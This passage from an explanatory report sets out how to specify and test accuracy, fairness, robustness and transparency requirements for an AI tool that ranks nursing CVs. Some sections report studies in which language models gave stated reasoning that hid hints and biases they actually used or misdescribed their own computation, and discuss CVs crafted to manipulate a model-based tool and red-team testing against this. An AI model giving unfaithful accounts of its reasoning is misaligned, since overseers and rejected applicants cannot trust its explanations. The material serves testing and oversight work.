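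| 4. Test conditions and data | The 25 nursing vacancies from the accuracy test, with the panel's 20 choices for each counted as qualified; names and photographs removed before the panel reads the CVs |
| 5. Threshold | A difference of at most 10 percentage points, after allowing for the margin of error; a ratio below 0.8 starts an investigation but doesn't fail the tool |
| 6. Who decides | Provider, employer and applicants' representatives agree the measure and threshold before the test; someone outside the development team runs it |
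| 7. Next test | Every six months; after any change to the scoring; whenever the alarm goes off |

A limit of 10 points is generous, because it would allow the tool to miss 10 more of every 100 qualified women than of every 100 qualified men. But 25 vacancies provide only 500 qualified people, and if half are women, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the tool has to show a gap of 2 points or less to pass. For a limit of 5 points, the provider would need at least 65 vacancies even if the tool showed no gap, and the panel would spend about 2,600 hours reading. If only 50 of the 500 people were men, the margin would be 13 points and no result could pass even the 10-point limit. The assessor should then record that the test was inconclusive, and the provider should collect more data.

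With groups A and B in place of women and men, the hospital's tool would meet the main requirement because its true positive rates are equal, but its ratio of 0.4 would trigger an investigation. The investigators would check the labels first. If a second panel found that the first had undervalued foreign diplomas, the provider would have to correct the labels, retrain the tool and test it again. If the second panel confirmed the labels, the tool would pass. The hospital group would still have reason to ask why so few group B applicants were qualified, and the cause might be where it advertises or who gets into nursing school.

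## Setting and testing a robustness requirement

A ranking tool could pass its accuracy and fairness tests and still reject a good nurse because her CV has two columns. A robust tool should not make this error. NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", so testers need a list of those circumstances before they can test for it.

Other official definitions are no easier to test. The OECD's page on its fourth principle, *Robustness, security and safety*, describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome "adverse conditions", which also have to be listed before they can be tested. ISO and IEC are drafting a standard on statistical tests of robustness, Part 3 of their ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. The December 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) keeps the older and stricter wording, performance maintained under "any circumstances", but also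 requires an organisation to write down which inputs the system should handle (its domain) and which unusual conditions it should withstand. For the ranking tool, the domain might be English CVs for nursing posts, in the file types the employer's website accepts.

### Variation, change over time and attack

The circumstances that could upset the tool are of three kinds, and each needs its own measure:

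| Kind of change | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | The same CV as a PDF and as a Word file | Share of decisions that differ between the two versions; worst-case accuracy over a stated set of changes |
| Change in the population | More applicants trained abroad than a year ago | Fall in accuracy between the original test and a test on recent applicants |
| Deliberate attack | An applicant tries to trick the tool into giving a higher score | Share of attempts that succeed, for a test team with a stated amount of time and access |

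Average accuracy under ordinary variation can hide how many cases fail under at least one change. Suppose the tool shortlists 74 of 100 CVs that the panel of recruiters would shortlist. The provider then separately tests a new layout, some synonyms and a different file type, and each edit makes the tool miss a different four of those 74 people. The tool still finds 70 of the 100 after any one edit, but only 62 people make the shortlist whichever version they send. That 62% is the worst-case accuracy, the share of cases that the tool gets right under every change in the set. Adding changes to the set can only lower the figure or leave it the same, so a provider that reports worst-case accuracy has to publish the list of changes with it.

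A change in the applicant population can lower accuracy even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool finds 80% of the strong applicants who trained locally and 50% of those who trained abroad. If the share trained abroad rises from 10% to 40%, the overall figure falls from 77% to 68%, below the 70% accuracy requirement. To detect this, the provider has to repeat the panel test on recent vacancies. The margin of error for the fall is wider than for either test result, because both results are estimates. With 500 panel choices in each test, a fall from 74% to 68% has a margin of nearly 6 points, so it could just about be chance. A rise in the number of CVs that the tool can't read is an easier warning sign to monitor, because it doesn't need a panel.

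Some CVs, such as those in French, fall outside the domain. The tool doesn't have to rank these well if it can recognise them and pass them to the recruiter. ISO accepts this as a way to achieve robustness, but the provider then has to test how well the tool recognises such CVs, for instance by counting how many of 200 French CVs it flags.

Attacks need a separate measure because attackers don't choose CVs at random. A tool that fails on one CV in a million is very robust to randomly chosen CVs, but not to someone who finds that CV and shares it online. The attack success rate also depends on how hard the testers try, so "no successful attacks" means little unless the report states how many people tried and for how long.

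### Testing harmless edits

Suppose the requirement is that harmless edits to a CV (layout, synonyms, file type) change at most 2% of decisions. The tester takes a CV, makes one edit, and ranks each version against the same 399 competitors. The decision has changed if one version reaches the top 20 and the other doesn't. ISO calls the two versions a minimal pair because they differ only in the feature under test.

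Nobody has to judge whether the applicant is qualified, so the provider avoids the panel's 1,000 hours of reading. Someone who knows nursing still has to check the edits, because "registered" has a legal meaning and a programmer may treat "registered nurse" and "qualified nurse" as synonyms.

Now suppose that 1.5% of decisions change. Whether the tool passes depends on the number of tests, by the same formula for the margin of error as in the accuracy requirement:

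| Paired tests | Decisions that changed | 95% interval | Does the tool meet the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | About 0.7% to 2.3% | Not shown |
| 3,000 | 45 | About 1.1% to 1.9% | Yes |

The tool passes only narrowly with 3,000 tests. The simple formula slightly understates the upper end for rates this low, and a stricter "exact" method puts it at about 2.0%, right at the limit. Two assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same 45 changes unless the requirement names the formula. With 4,000 tests and the same rate, the tool would pass by either method. The tests should also be independent. Three edits to each of 1,000 CVs give 3,000 pairs but less information than one edit to each of 3,000 CVs, because a CV near the cutoff may well cross it all three times.

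A tool can meet a 2% limit and still change the outcome for a much larger share of shortlisted applicants. This tool shortlists only 5% of applicants, or about 150 of the 3,000 CVs. If 22 of the 45 changed decisions removed someone from the shortlist, then 15% of shortlisted applicants lost their place because of an edit that shouldn't matter. The provider should add a second limit that covers only shortlisted CVs. The 25 nursing vacancies supply 500 of these, and with a 10% limit the tool would pass by the exact method if no more than 36 of them dropped off the shortlist.

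A tool that ranked applicants alphabetically by surname would pass both limits perfectly. The paired test measures stability, which is only part of maintaining performance, so it can supplement the accuracy test but not replace it. Here is the form, with entries for the steps where robustness differs from accuracy:

| Step | Entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| 1. Harm | An applicant misses the cut because of how the CV looks or is worded, not what it contains |
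| 2. Property | Robustness to ordinary variation: harmless edits don't decide who reaches the shortlist |
| 3. Measure | Share of pairs in which the decision differs; share of shortlisted CVs that drop out |
| 4. Test conditions and data | 4,000 CVs from the 25 vacancies, with one random edit each from a published list, plus all 500 shortlisted CVs; a nursing recruiter checks the list |
| 5. Threshold | At most 2% and 10%, after allowing for the margin of error by the exact method |
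| 7. Next test | Every six months; after any change to the scoring, the file reader or the hardware |

Hardware is on the list because ISO's draft recommends checking that a system still meets its thresholds after its neural network is moved to different chips. The move can change the precision of the network's arithmetic, and a shift of a hundredth of a point in the scores could swap the 20th and 21st applicants. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of changes, such as a two-column layout in an unusual file type, because a tool may handle each change separately but not both together.

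### Rare failures

Some failures should be much rarer than 2%. Suppose the tool sometimes reads a CV as blank and scores it zero without reporting an error. If this happens at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests show no such failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

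Running 3,000 tests without a failure therefore shows that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 tests if none fail, or about 47,000 if one fails. Automated tests of a file reader can reach those numbers. The architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours would need 300 million hours of driving without a failure, which would take a single car more than 34,000 years.

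### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Tests try only a sample of the possible changes to an input, while a proof can cover every change of a given kind. In Part 2 of the series, ISO (2023) describes formal methods, which can prove that the system meets a stated requirement, find a counterexample, or give no answer. Most of the proofs are local, meaning they apply only to one input and others close to it. A proof that no rotation of up to 5 degrees changes the label on one photograph of a car doesn't show that the same is true of the next photograph. Formal methods are also hard to apply to large networks, and ISO singles out the self-attention layers in transformers, the design behind most language models, as especially hard to verify.

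Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee for networks too large for those methods. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The tester adds random noise to an input, runs the classifier, repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise, and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p (above one half), no change to the original input smaller than R can alter it:

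R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change to the input is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its numbers. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, R is 1.16.

A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the guarantee would cover a change of about 0.0017 to each number, which nobody would notice. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of the test images against changes of size up to 0.5. Raising σ usually lowers p, so the tester can't enlarge the radius indefinitely by adding noise. The tester also has to estimate p from a limited number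 of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

The guarantee suits CVs poorly, because the size of an edit says little about how much it changes the meaning. Deleting "not yet" from "not yet registered" is a small edit that should change the decision, while switching to two columns may alter most of the file but should leave the decision the same. Researchers have developed guarantees for swapping words from a fixed list of synonyms, which fit CVs better but don't cover layout or file type. No guarantee of this sort shows that the original decision was right, or that the tool will suit next year's applicants. If the list of allowed edits is short enough to produce only 40 versions of a CV, the provider can run all 40 to check whether any of them changes the decision for that CV, without needing a mathematical guarantee.

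### Does robustness cost accuracy?

NIST warns that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension with one another". The evidence comes mostly from deliberate attacks on image classifiers. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network on deliberately altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. It classified 87% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95% for a network trained in the usual way. Under attack, it still classified 46% correctly, while the usual network got almost everything wrong.

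A year later Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that in some cases no training method can avoid the conflict. In their example, one clue is right 95% of the time and hard to alter, while many weak clues are together right more than 99% of the time but easy to alter. A classifier that relies on the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate has to rely on the weak clues, and its accuracy under attack can't exceed 19%. A ranking tool could involve a similar trade-off between relying on a nursing licence, which the employer can check, and relying on dozens of phrases that good nurses happen to use.

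Real data may be easier to handle than this example. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that, in several standard image collections, pictures from different categories differ by more than attackers are allowed to change them. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore be possible, and they attributed the gap between accuracy and robustness seen in practice to training methods. Later results partly support this. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 74% under attack. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, partly because some altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object.

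With ordinary variation, the two properties mostly improve together. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old ones generally did better on the new ones too. All of this evidence concerns images, so it is only a rough guide to CVs. Still, a provider that blames poor results on two-column CVs on its pursuit of accuracy should have to produce its own measurements. (What to do if the conflict turns out to be real is a question for the whole set of requirements.)

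### Procedures without thresholds

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it gives no figure for either. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this resilience, and covers attacks separately, under cybersecurity. Article 13 is more useful to a tester because it requires the provider's instructions to state the level of robustness the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The provider of the ranking tool therefore has to include at least part of its list of circumstances in the instructions.

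The ISO/IEC series doesn't supply thresholds either. Part 1 is an overview, published as a technical report (ISO, 2021). Part 2 requires anyone who checks a system's sensitivity to state the domain and the thresholds, but lets the organisation choose both. Part 3 has the strictest procedure. The organisation must set its thresholds before the assessment, justify them in writing, and apply them to fresh data while the system is in use, more often where the risk is higher. As under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider could still choose a lenient limit, such as 10% instead of 2%. According to ISO, voting on the draft of Part 3 has closed, but the standard was still under development in June 2026.

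The European standards will probably be similar. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, warns that prescribing accuracy thresholds, or a way to measure robustness, may not be possible for every high-risk system. The JRC expects the standards to give criteria for choosing measures and test conditions. CEN has yet to publish a current draft on either property, but it describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector", so that part is unlikely to set an accuracy figure for recruitment tools. A separate draft on cybersecurity covers attacks. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard adequately achieves its goal. Cybersecurity could therefore end up with a more definite test than accuracy or robustness,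 although people may disagree about what counts as "adequately".

### The NIST proof and continuous monitoring

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that no finite set of guardrails can protect a system based on a language model against every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that should stop a system from acting on prompts that its owner forbids. By this proof, a test team can report that it found no way to manipulate such a system, but it cannot show that no way exists. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, which announced the proof on 9 June 2026.

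The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. It runs roughly as follows:

- Suppose a checker could prove, for some forbidden prompt, that every program able to print that prompt is longer than n bits.
- A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found that one, and print the prompt.
- When n is large, this search program is itself shorter than n bits, which contradicts what the checker proved.
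- So the checker can never prove such a statement, although for some forbidden prompts the statement is true.

In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) first assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power, then extends the argument to real systems, which have a maximum prompt length. The theorem doesn't depend on the system's design, but it covers only what people can extract through prompts.

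The result shows at most that a successful prompt exists. It doesn't show how to find one or how common they are, so a system could resist 99.9% of attempts without contradicting it. It is also questionable whether the theorem applies to guardrails. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be secure, though useless. And if prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the main obstacle is that there are too many to check, as Vassilev also points out.

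Vassilev cites recent tests in which prompt-based attacks succeeded against AI agents almost every time. Even without the proof, that is reason enough not to rely on a single test before release. To make attacks not worth attempting, NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new hostile prompts, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

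If the ranking tool uses a language model, each CV is a text from a stranger who wants a high score, so the advice applies. "No CV can manipulate the tool" would be a bad requirement, because no amount of testing could show that the tool meets it. The provider could instead commit to things that an assessor can check:

- Two testers from outside the development team spend five days every quarter trying to manipulate the tool, and at most 1% of their attempts succeed.
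- The provider blocks every successful method within 14 days and adds it to a permanent set of tests.
- The employer can use the logs to find the vacancies that an attack affected, and rank those applicants again.

The provider should describe these updates in its first conformity assessment, so they are less likely to count as substantial modifications under the AI Act. It should also repeat the paired tests after each update, because a stricter filter may start to reject honest applicants with two-column CVs.

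## Setting and testing transparency and explainability requirements

Even a robust tool will sometimes reject a good nurse by mistake. She can't object unless she knows that software scored her CV, and to object effectively she also needs to know what it got wrong. The recruiter needs different information, such as how far to rely on the ranking, and a regulator may want to reconstruct a score from last year. A transparency requirement therefore has to specify who gets the information, what it covers and what they will use it for.

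Sources define transparency, explainability and interpretability differently. NIST uses transparency for what happened, explainability for how and interpretability for why, while Amazon's definitions nearly swap the last two. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* defines interpretability as knowing both how and why a model performed as it did, and treats it as part of transparency. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. If a contract requires "explainability", the provider might describe the scoring method when the employer expected reasons for each score. It is safer to write down the question that the reader must be able to answer, such as "Why did this CV score 41?"

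### Four separate duties

Official texts use "transparency" for at least four duties:

| Duty | Who needs it, and why | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that AI is in use | Applicants, so that they know there is something to ask about | 1.3: make people aware of their interactions with AI | Article 50, for direct interaction with AI and some AI-generated content; Article 26, for high-risk decisions |
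| Document the system | The employer, to use and oversee the tool properly | 1.3: general understanding, including capabilities and limitations | Article 13 |
| Explain a single decision | A rejected applicant, to understand or contest it | 1.3: plain information where feasible and useful; enough to challenge the output | Article 86 |
| Keep logs | Anyone who investigates a decision later | 1.5: traceability | Article 12 |

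The employer's duty to notify applicants about the ranking tool comes from Article 26. Article 50, which has "transparency obligations" in its title, mostly doesn't apply because applicants never interact with the tool directly. If the provider added a chatbot that asked applicants about their experience, both articles would apply.

Under Article 86, the employer has to explain the decision, although the provider designed the scoring. The employer can pass on only what the provider has documented or the tool has logged. Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically, but doesn't specifically require it to record the reasons for each score. A provider might therefore comply with Article 12 and leave the employer unable to explain the 41. The employer should ask in the contract for a log that stores, with every score, the version of the tool, the details it extracted from the CV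 and the main factors in the score. (CEN's draft on logging, part of its trustworthiness framework, covers how long to keep such records.)

Logs are fairly easy to test. An assessor picks 50 past applicants at random, and someone outside the development team tries to reproduce each score from the log. If all 50 attempts succeed, the assessor can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 6% of scores cannot be reproduced.

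### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores documentation

Documentation can also be tested with yes/no questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 of them, called indicators, to score 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which a product like the ranking tool may run. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. One is whether the developer discloses how much energy the final training run used. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a satisfactory answer. A developer gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

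Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The indicators are therefore reasonably testable, although two assessors would disagree on about 11 of the 100 for a typical company. After the team showed each company its scores, the companies' clarifications and new disclosures raised the scores by nearly 10 points on average.

There have been three editions:

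| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents, which the team collected | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies; the team compiled the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95. The lowest score in 2023 was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2025, the lowest was 14, shared by xAI and Midjourney.

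Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports the latest fall in the mean score, from 58 to 41, as a loss of transparency, while noting that the criteria had changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team produced the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. It also deliberately made some indicators stricter, so the two means are not directly comparable.

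The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four new companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 mean would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall in the mean. Specific disclosures are better evidence of a decline in transparency than mean scores. For instance, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

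A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, not that its disclosures are true or useful. The scorers work from companies' reports and public documents, so a false figure could earn a point. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". A developer can still earn the point for energy use without giving a figure, by disclosing that it doesn't have one and naming the cloud company that does.

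The provider of the ranking tool can borrow the format if it words the questions strictly. "Does the documentation describe the tool's limitations?" is a poor indicator because one vague sentence would satisfy it. "Do the instructions give the tool's accuracy, with the margin of error, for every occupation, language and shortlist length tested?" is just as easy to score and much more useful to an employer. An assessor would have to rerun some of the tests to find out whether the answers are true.

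### When explanation methods disagree

Explaining a single decision is harder. Many scoring models produce only a number, so developers use a separate program to explain it. The usual methods rate how much each feature of the input, such as a phrase in a CV, contributed to the result. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. SHAP divides the result among the features. Other methods calculate how sensitive the result is to each part of the input.

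*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six such methods to the same predictions. One measure of agreement was the share of top features that two methods had in common. If two methods each list five reasons for the nurse's 41 and three are the same, their agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts only shared features that have the same rank in both lists. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure. LIME and SHAP agreed much better on photographs, sharing 95% of their top features. The news result is probably the better guide here because CVs are also text.

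Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met this problem at work. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study, people either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make explanations more consistent, but two methods that agree can both be wrong. The provider of the ranking tool could run several methods and show the applicant whichever result is easiest to defend, so it should choose one method in advance and test it.

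### Whether a model's stated reasoning is the real reason

If the tool uses a language model, the provider can have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a score. Providers may be tempted to send this text to applicants as the explanation because it is easy to read.

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's chain of thought isn't a sufficient explanation without further checks. They review experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". The models usually gave the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

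All three models are now old, and Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites findings that stated reasoning tends to be accurate when a model needs it to do the task. This is somewhat reassuring for hard mathematics, but a model can probably score a CV without writing out any reasoning, so the findings may not apply to CV scoring.

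Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested CV screening directly. Seven models, most of them released in 2025, decided whether to interview candidates, using a set of 1,336 CVs paired with job descriptions. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as a name or a pronoun. In several models, signs of gender or ethnicity moved the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points, in favour of women and of people with Black-sounding names. To count as unstated, a bias had to appear as a justification in no more than 30% of the decisions that flipped. A man who lost an interview this way could read the model's reasoning and find only remarks about his experience. (Some of the effects are uncertain. Across the three tasks in the study, a third of the detected biases had confidence intervals that included zero.)

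In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had probably misled it. The researchers also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none improved the agent's predictions of the effects of such edits. An investigation of one behaviour cost $1 to $2.

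The provider can test its explanations in the same way. If the stated reason for the score of 41 is that the CV doesn't mention a nursing licence, adding a licence to a copy of the CV should raise the score. Changing a detail that isn't among the stated reasons, such as the applicant's first name, should make almost no difference. A requirement could be that, in a sample of 200 rejected CVs, the first kind of edit raises the score in at least 90% of cases and the second changes it by more than 2 points in at most 5%. Both limits are needed because an explanation that listed everything in the CV would easily pass the first.

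### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An accurate explanation may not help people notice an AI system's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations led people to follow the advice more often, but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Their decisions improved overall because the advice was usually right. With a less accurate system, the same explanations could make decisions worse.

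Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, even though agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. A recruiter who sees both skills and experience rated "strong" might make the same mistake.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. People were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, had more encouraging results with explanations that pointed to the relevant evidence and showed how it supported the verdict. People who saw these explanations didn't rely on wrong advice more than people who saw none. The provider should therefore show the recruiter the lines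 of the CV behind a score rather than a fluent summary, although carefully chosen lines could also mislead.

None of this helps the 380 applicants below the cut. The recruiter sees explanations only for the 20 people on the shortlist, so she can use them to spot a weak candidate whom the tool overrated, but not a strong one it missed. The rejected applicant is the person most likely to notice the second kind of mistake.

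### What an applicant needs to contest a decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from learning how to get a better one next time. Telling a nurse "With a licence you would have scored 68" helps if she has no licence, but if she has one, she needs to know that the tool missed it so she can contest the score.

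*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that such "what if" statements also help people contest decisions, because a candidate who learns only that a system rejected her has nothing to challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues reply in effect that standard explanations can at most reveal an error in a similar case, which doesn't show that her own rejection was wrong. Both points have merit. If a proxy for her sex lowered her score by 12 points, that alone is grounds for complaint, but most "what if" statements only describe how the tool behaves.

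According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence should lead an employer to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **Wrong information.** The tool recorded no licence, but the CV contains one.
- **Overlooked evidence.** The applicant has already done the same job well as an agency nurse, and the tool didn't take this into account.
- **Equally good models that disagree.** Three versions of the tool are equally accurate but rank her 15th, 60th and 200th, so her rejection depends on which version the provider happened to choose.

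An applicant can supply the first two kinds of evidence if she can see what the tool extracted from her CV. She can't discover the third, so the provider would have to run that check itself and pass any cases it finds to the recruiter. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside complaints about the employer's standards, such as an unreasonable demand for ten years' experience, and the list doesn't cover them.

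### Two requirements for the notice

The provider and the employer could require only that a notice exists, or also that rejected applicants can use it to contest a decision. Here is the seven-step form for both, with invented entries:

| Step | The notice exists | Applicants can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Applicants don't know that software scores their CVs | A wrongly rejected applicant can't get the mistake corrected |
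| 2. Property | Transparency: every applicant can learn that software will score the CV | Contestability: a rejected applicant can find a mistake and have a person correct it before the employer fills the post |
| 3. Measure | Yes or no: the notice appears on the application page, above the "submit" button | The share of wrongly rejected test applicants whose challenge gets their CV to the recruiter; the same share for those rightly rejected |
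| 4. Test conditions and data | One test application for each vacancy, on a phone and on a computer | 400 volunteers with nursing experience, each with a CV to treat as their own and a rejection notice listing what the tool extracted; half the cases contain a planted error, such as an unread licence; the employer's usual reviewers don't know which |
| 5. Threshold | Yes for every vacancy | At least 60% of the wrongly rejected and at most 10% of the rightly rejected, after allowing for the margin of error |
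| 6. Who decides | Provider and employer agree the wording; anyone can check the page | Provider, employer and applicants' representatives agree the thresholds; someone outside both companies runs the test |
| 7. Next test | Whenever the application page changes | Every year; after any change to the notice or the review procedure |

With 200 wrongly rejected volunteers, the margin of error is between 6 and 7 points, so about 67% of them have to succeed. The 10% limit prevents a reviewer from passing by accepting every challenge. The 60% figure is little more than a guess. There seems to be no published experiment in which rejected job applicants use a notice to contest a decision, so the provider should run a small pilot first. It should also give some volunteers only the bare notice, to measure how much the extra information helps.

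Testing the first requirement means checking a page, which takes a few minutes per vacancy. The requirement has limited value, because an employer can meet it with one sentence and offer no way to reply. But without that sentence, the nurse might never ask for the explanation that Article 86 entitles her to.

The second requirement takes much more time. If each volunteer spends 20 minutes, the test takes about 133 hours of their time, plus the reviewers' time. Real challenges would also need reviewing. If 38 of the 380 rejected applicants contested the result and each review took 10 minutes, the reviews would take a little over 6 hours per vacancy, compared with about 13 hours to read all 400 CVs at two minutes each. If more than 80 people contested, the reviews would take longer than reading every CV, and the employer might as well read them all from the start.

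In return, some good nurses get a second chance, and the provider learns about faults that its own tests missed. If ten applicants report that their licences weren't read, the provider can correct the fault for everyone, including people who never complained. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' survey wanted a right of appeal, but the survey doesn't show that people can use one. A small employer probably can't afford the full test. The provider could instead use a standard notice for all its customers and test once whether applicants find the planted errors. Each employer would then check its own reviewers on a few dozen cases.

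## Deciding what to do when requirements conflict

The provider now has requirements for accuracy, fairness, robustness and transparency, and meeting one of them can make another harder to meet. For example, telling each rejected applicant what the tool extracted from her CV helps her contest a mistake, but it also shows other applicants what to fake. Before relaxing one requirement to meet another, the provider should check that it has to, because some conflicts come from a poor measure or design.

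### Checking whether a conflict is real

The measure is easier to check. Suppose the provider changes the tool to treat women and men more equally, and its agreement with past recruiters' choices falls from 74% to 68%. If past recruiters favoured men, a fairer tool has to agree with them less often, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the tool is less accurate. The new version might be more accurate when tested against the choices of a panel that read the CVs without names.

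If the conflict survives a better measure, the provider should try other designs. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Pannekoek and Spigler, who trained models to predict from census records who earns more than $50,000 a year. They made each type of model both private and fair, and measured the gap between groups in the share of people predicted to earn that much:

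| Type of model | Accuracy, ordinary version | Accuracy, private and fair version | Gap, ordinary version | Gap, private and fair version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.1% | 83.0% | 13.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Logistic regression (a simpler formula) | 83.8% | 74.9% | 15.8 points | 0.3 points |

A team that had tried only logistic regression would have reported a severe conflict, while the neural network lost about one point of accuracy. The comparison is slightly uneven, because logistic regression closed the gap almost completely. But that may not be much of an achievement, since about three-quarters of the people in these records earn $50,000 or less. A program that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate and have no gap.

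Some conflicts, such as those between fairness measures when base rates differ, are arithmetical, so no design can avoid them. Others are unavoidable only in an extreme form. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that no useful model can be exactly fair and also satisfy differential privacy, a strict mathematical standard. The same researchers found a method that achieves approximate fairness, so the proof doesn't rule out a requirement that allows a gap of up to 10 points. For most conflicts, including accuracy against robustness, no general proof covers a real product, so the provider can show only that none of the designs it tried met both requirements. It should list those designs so that somebody else can suggest another.

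### Privacy against fairness

An assessor can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing each applicant's ethnicity, which some applicants would rather not disclose. Article 4a of the AI Act resolves part of this conflict by allowing sensitive data to be used for bias testing under strict conditions.

A technique called randomised response can protect applicants further. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and software on each applicant's own device reports her true group with 75% probability and the other group with 25% probability. Nobody can then be sure of any applicant's group. If the tool finds a share *a* of the qualified people in one group and *b* in the other, the rates for the reported groups are 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* and 0.25*a* + 0.75*b*. The difference between these rates is half the true difference, so the assessor doubles it.

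Doubling the difference also doubles the margin of error. With 25 vacancies, the margin on the fairness test would rise from about 8 points to 16, so no result could pass the 10-point limit. To get back to 8 points, the provider would need 100 vacancies and 4,000 hours of reading by the panel. In this case, better privacy means much more work to check fairness, though it doesn't make the tool less fair.

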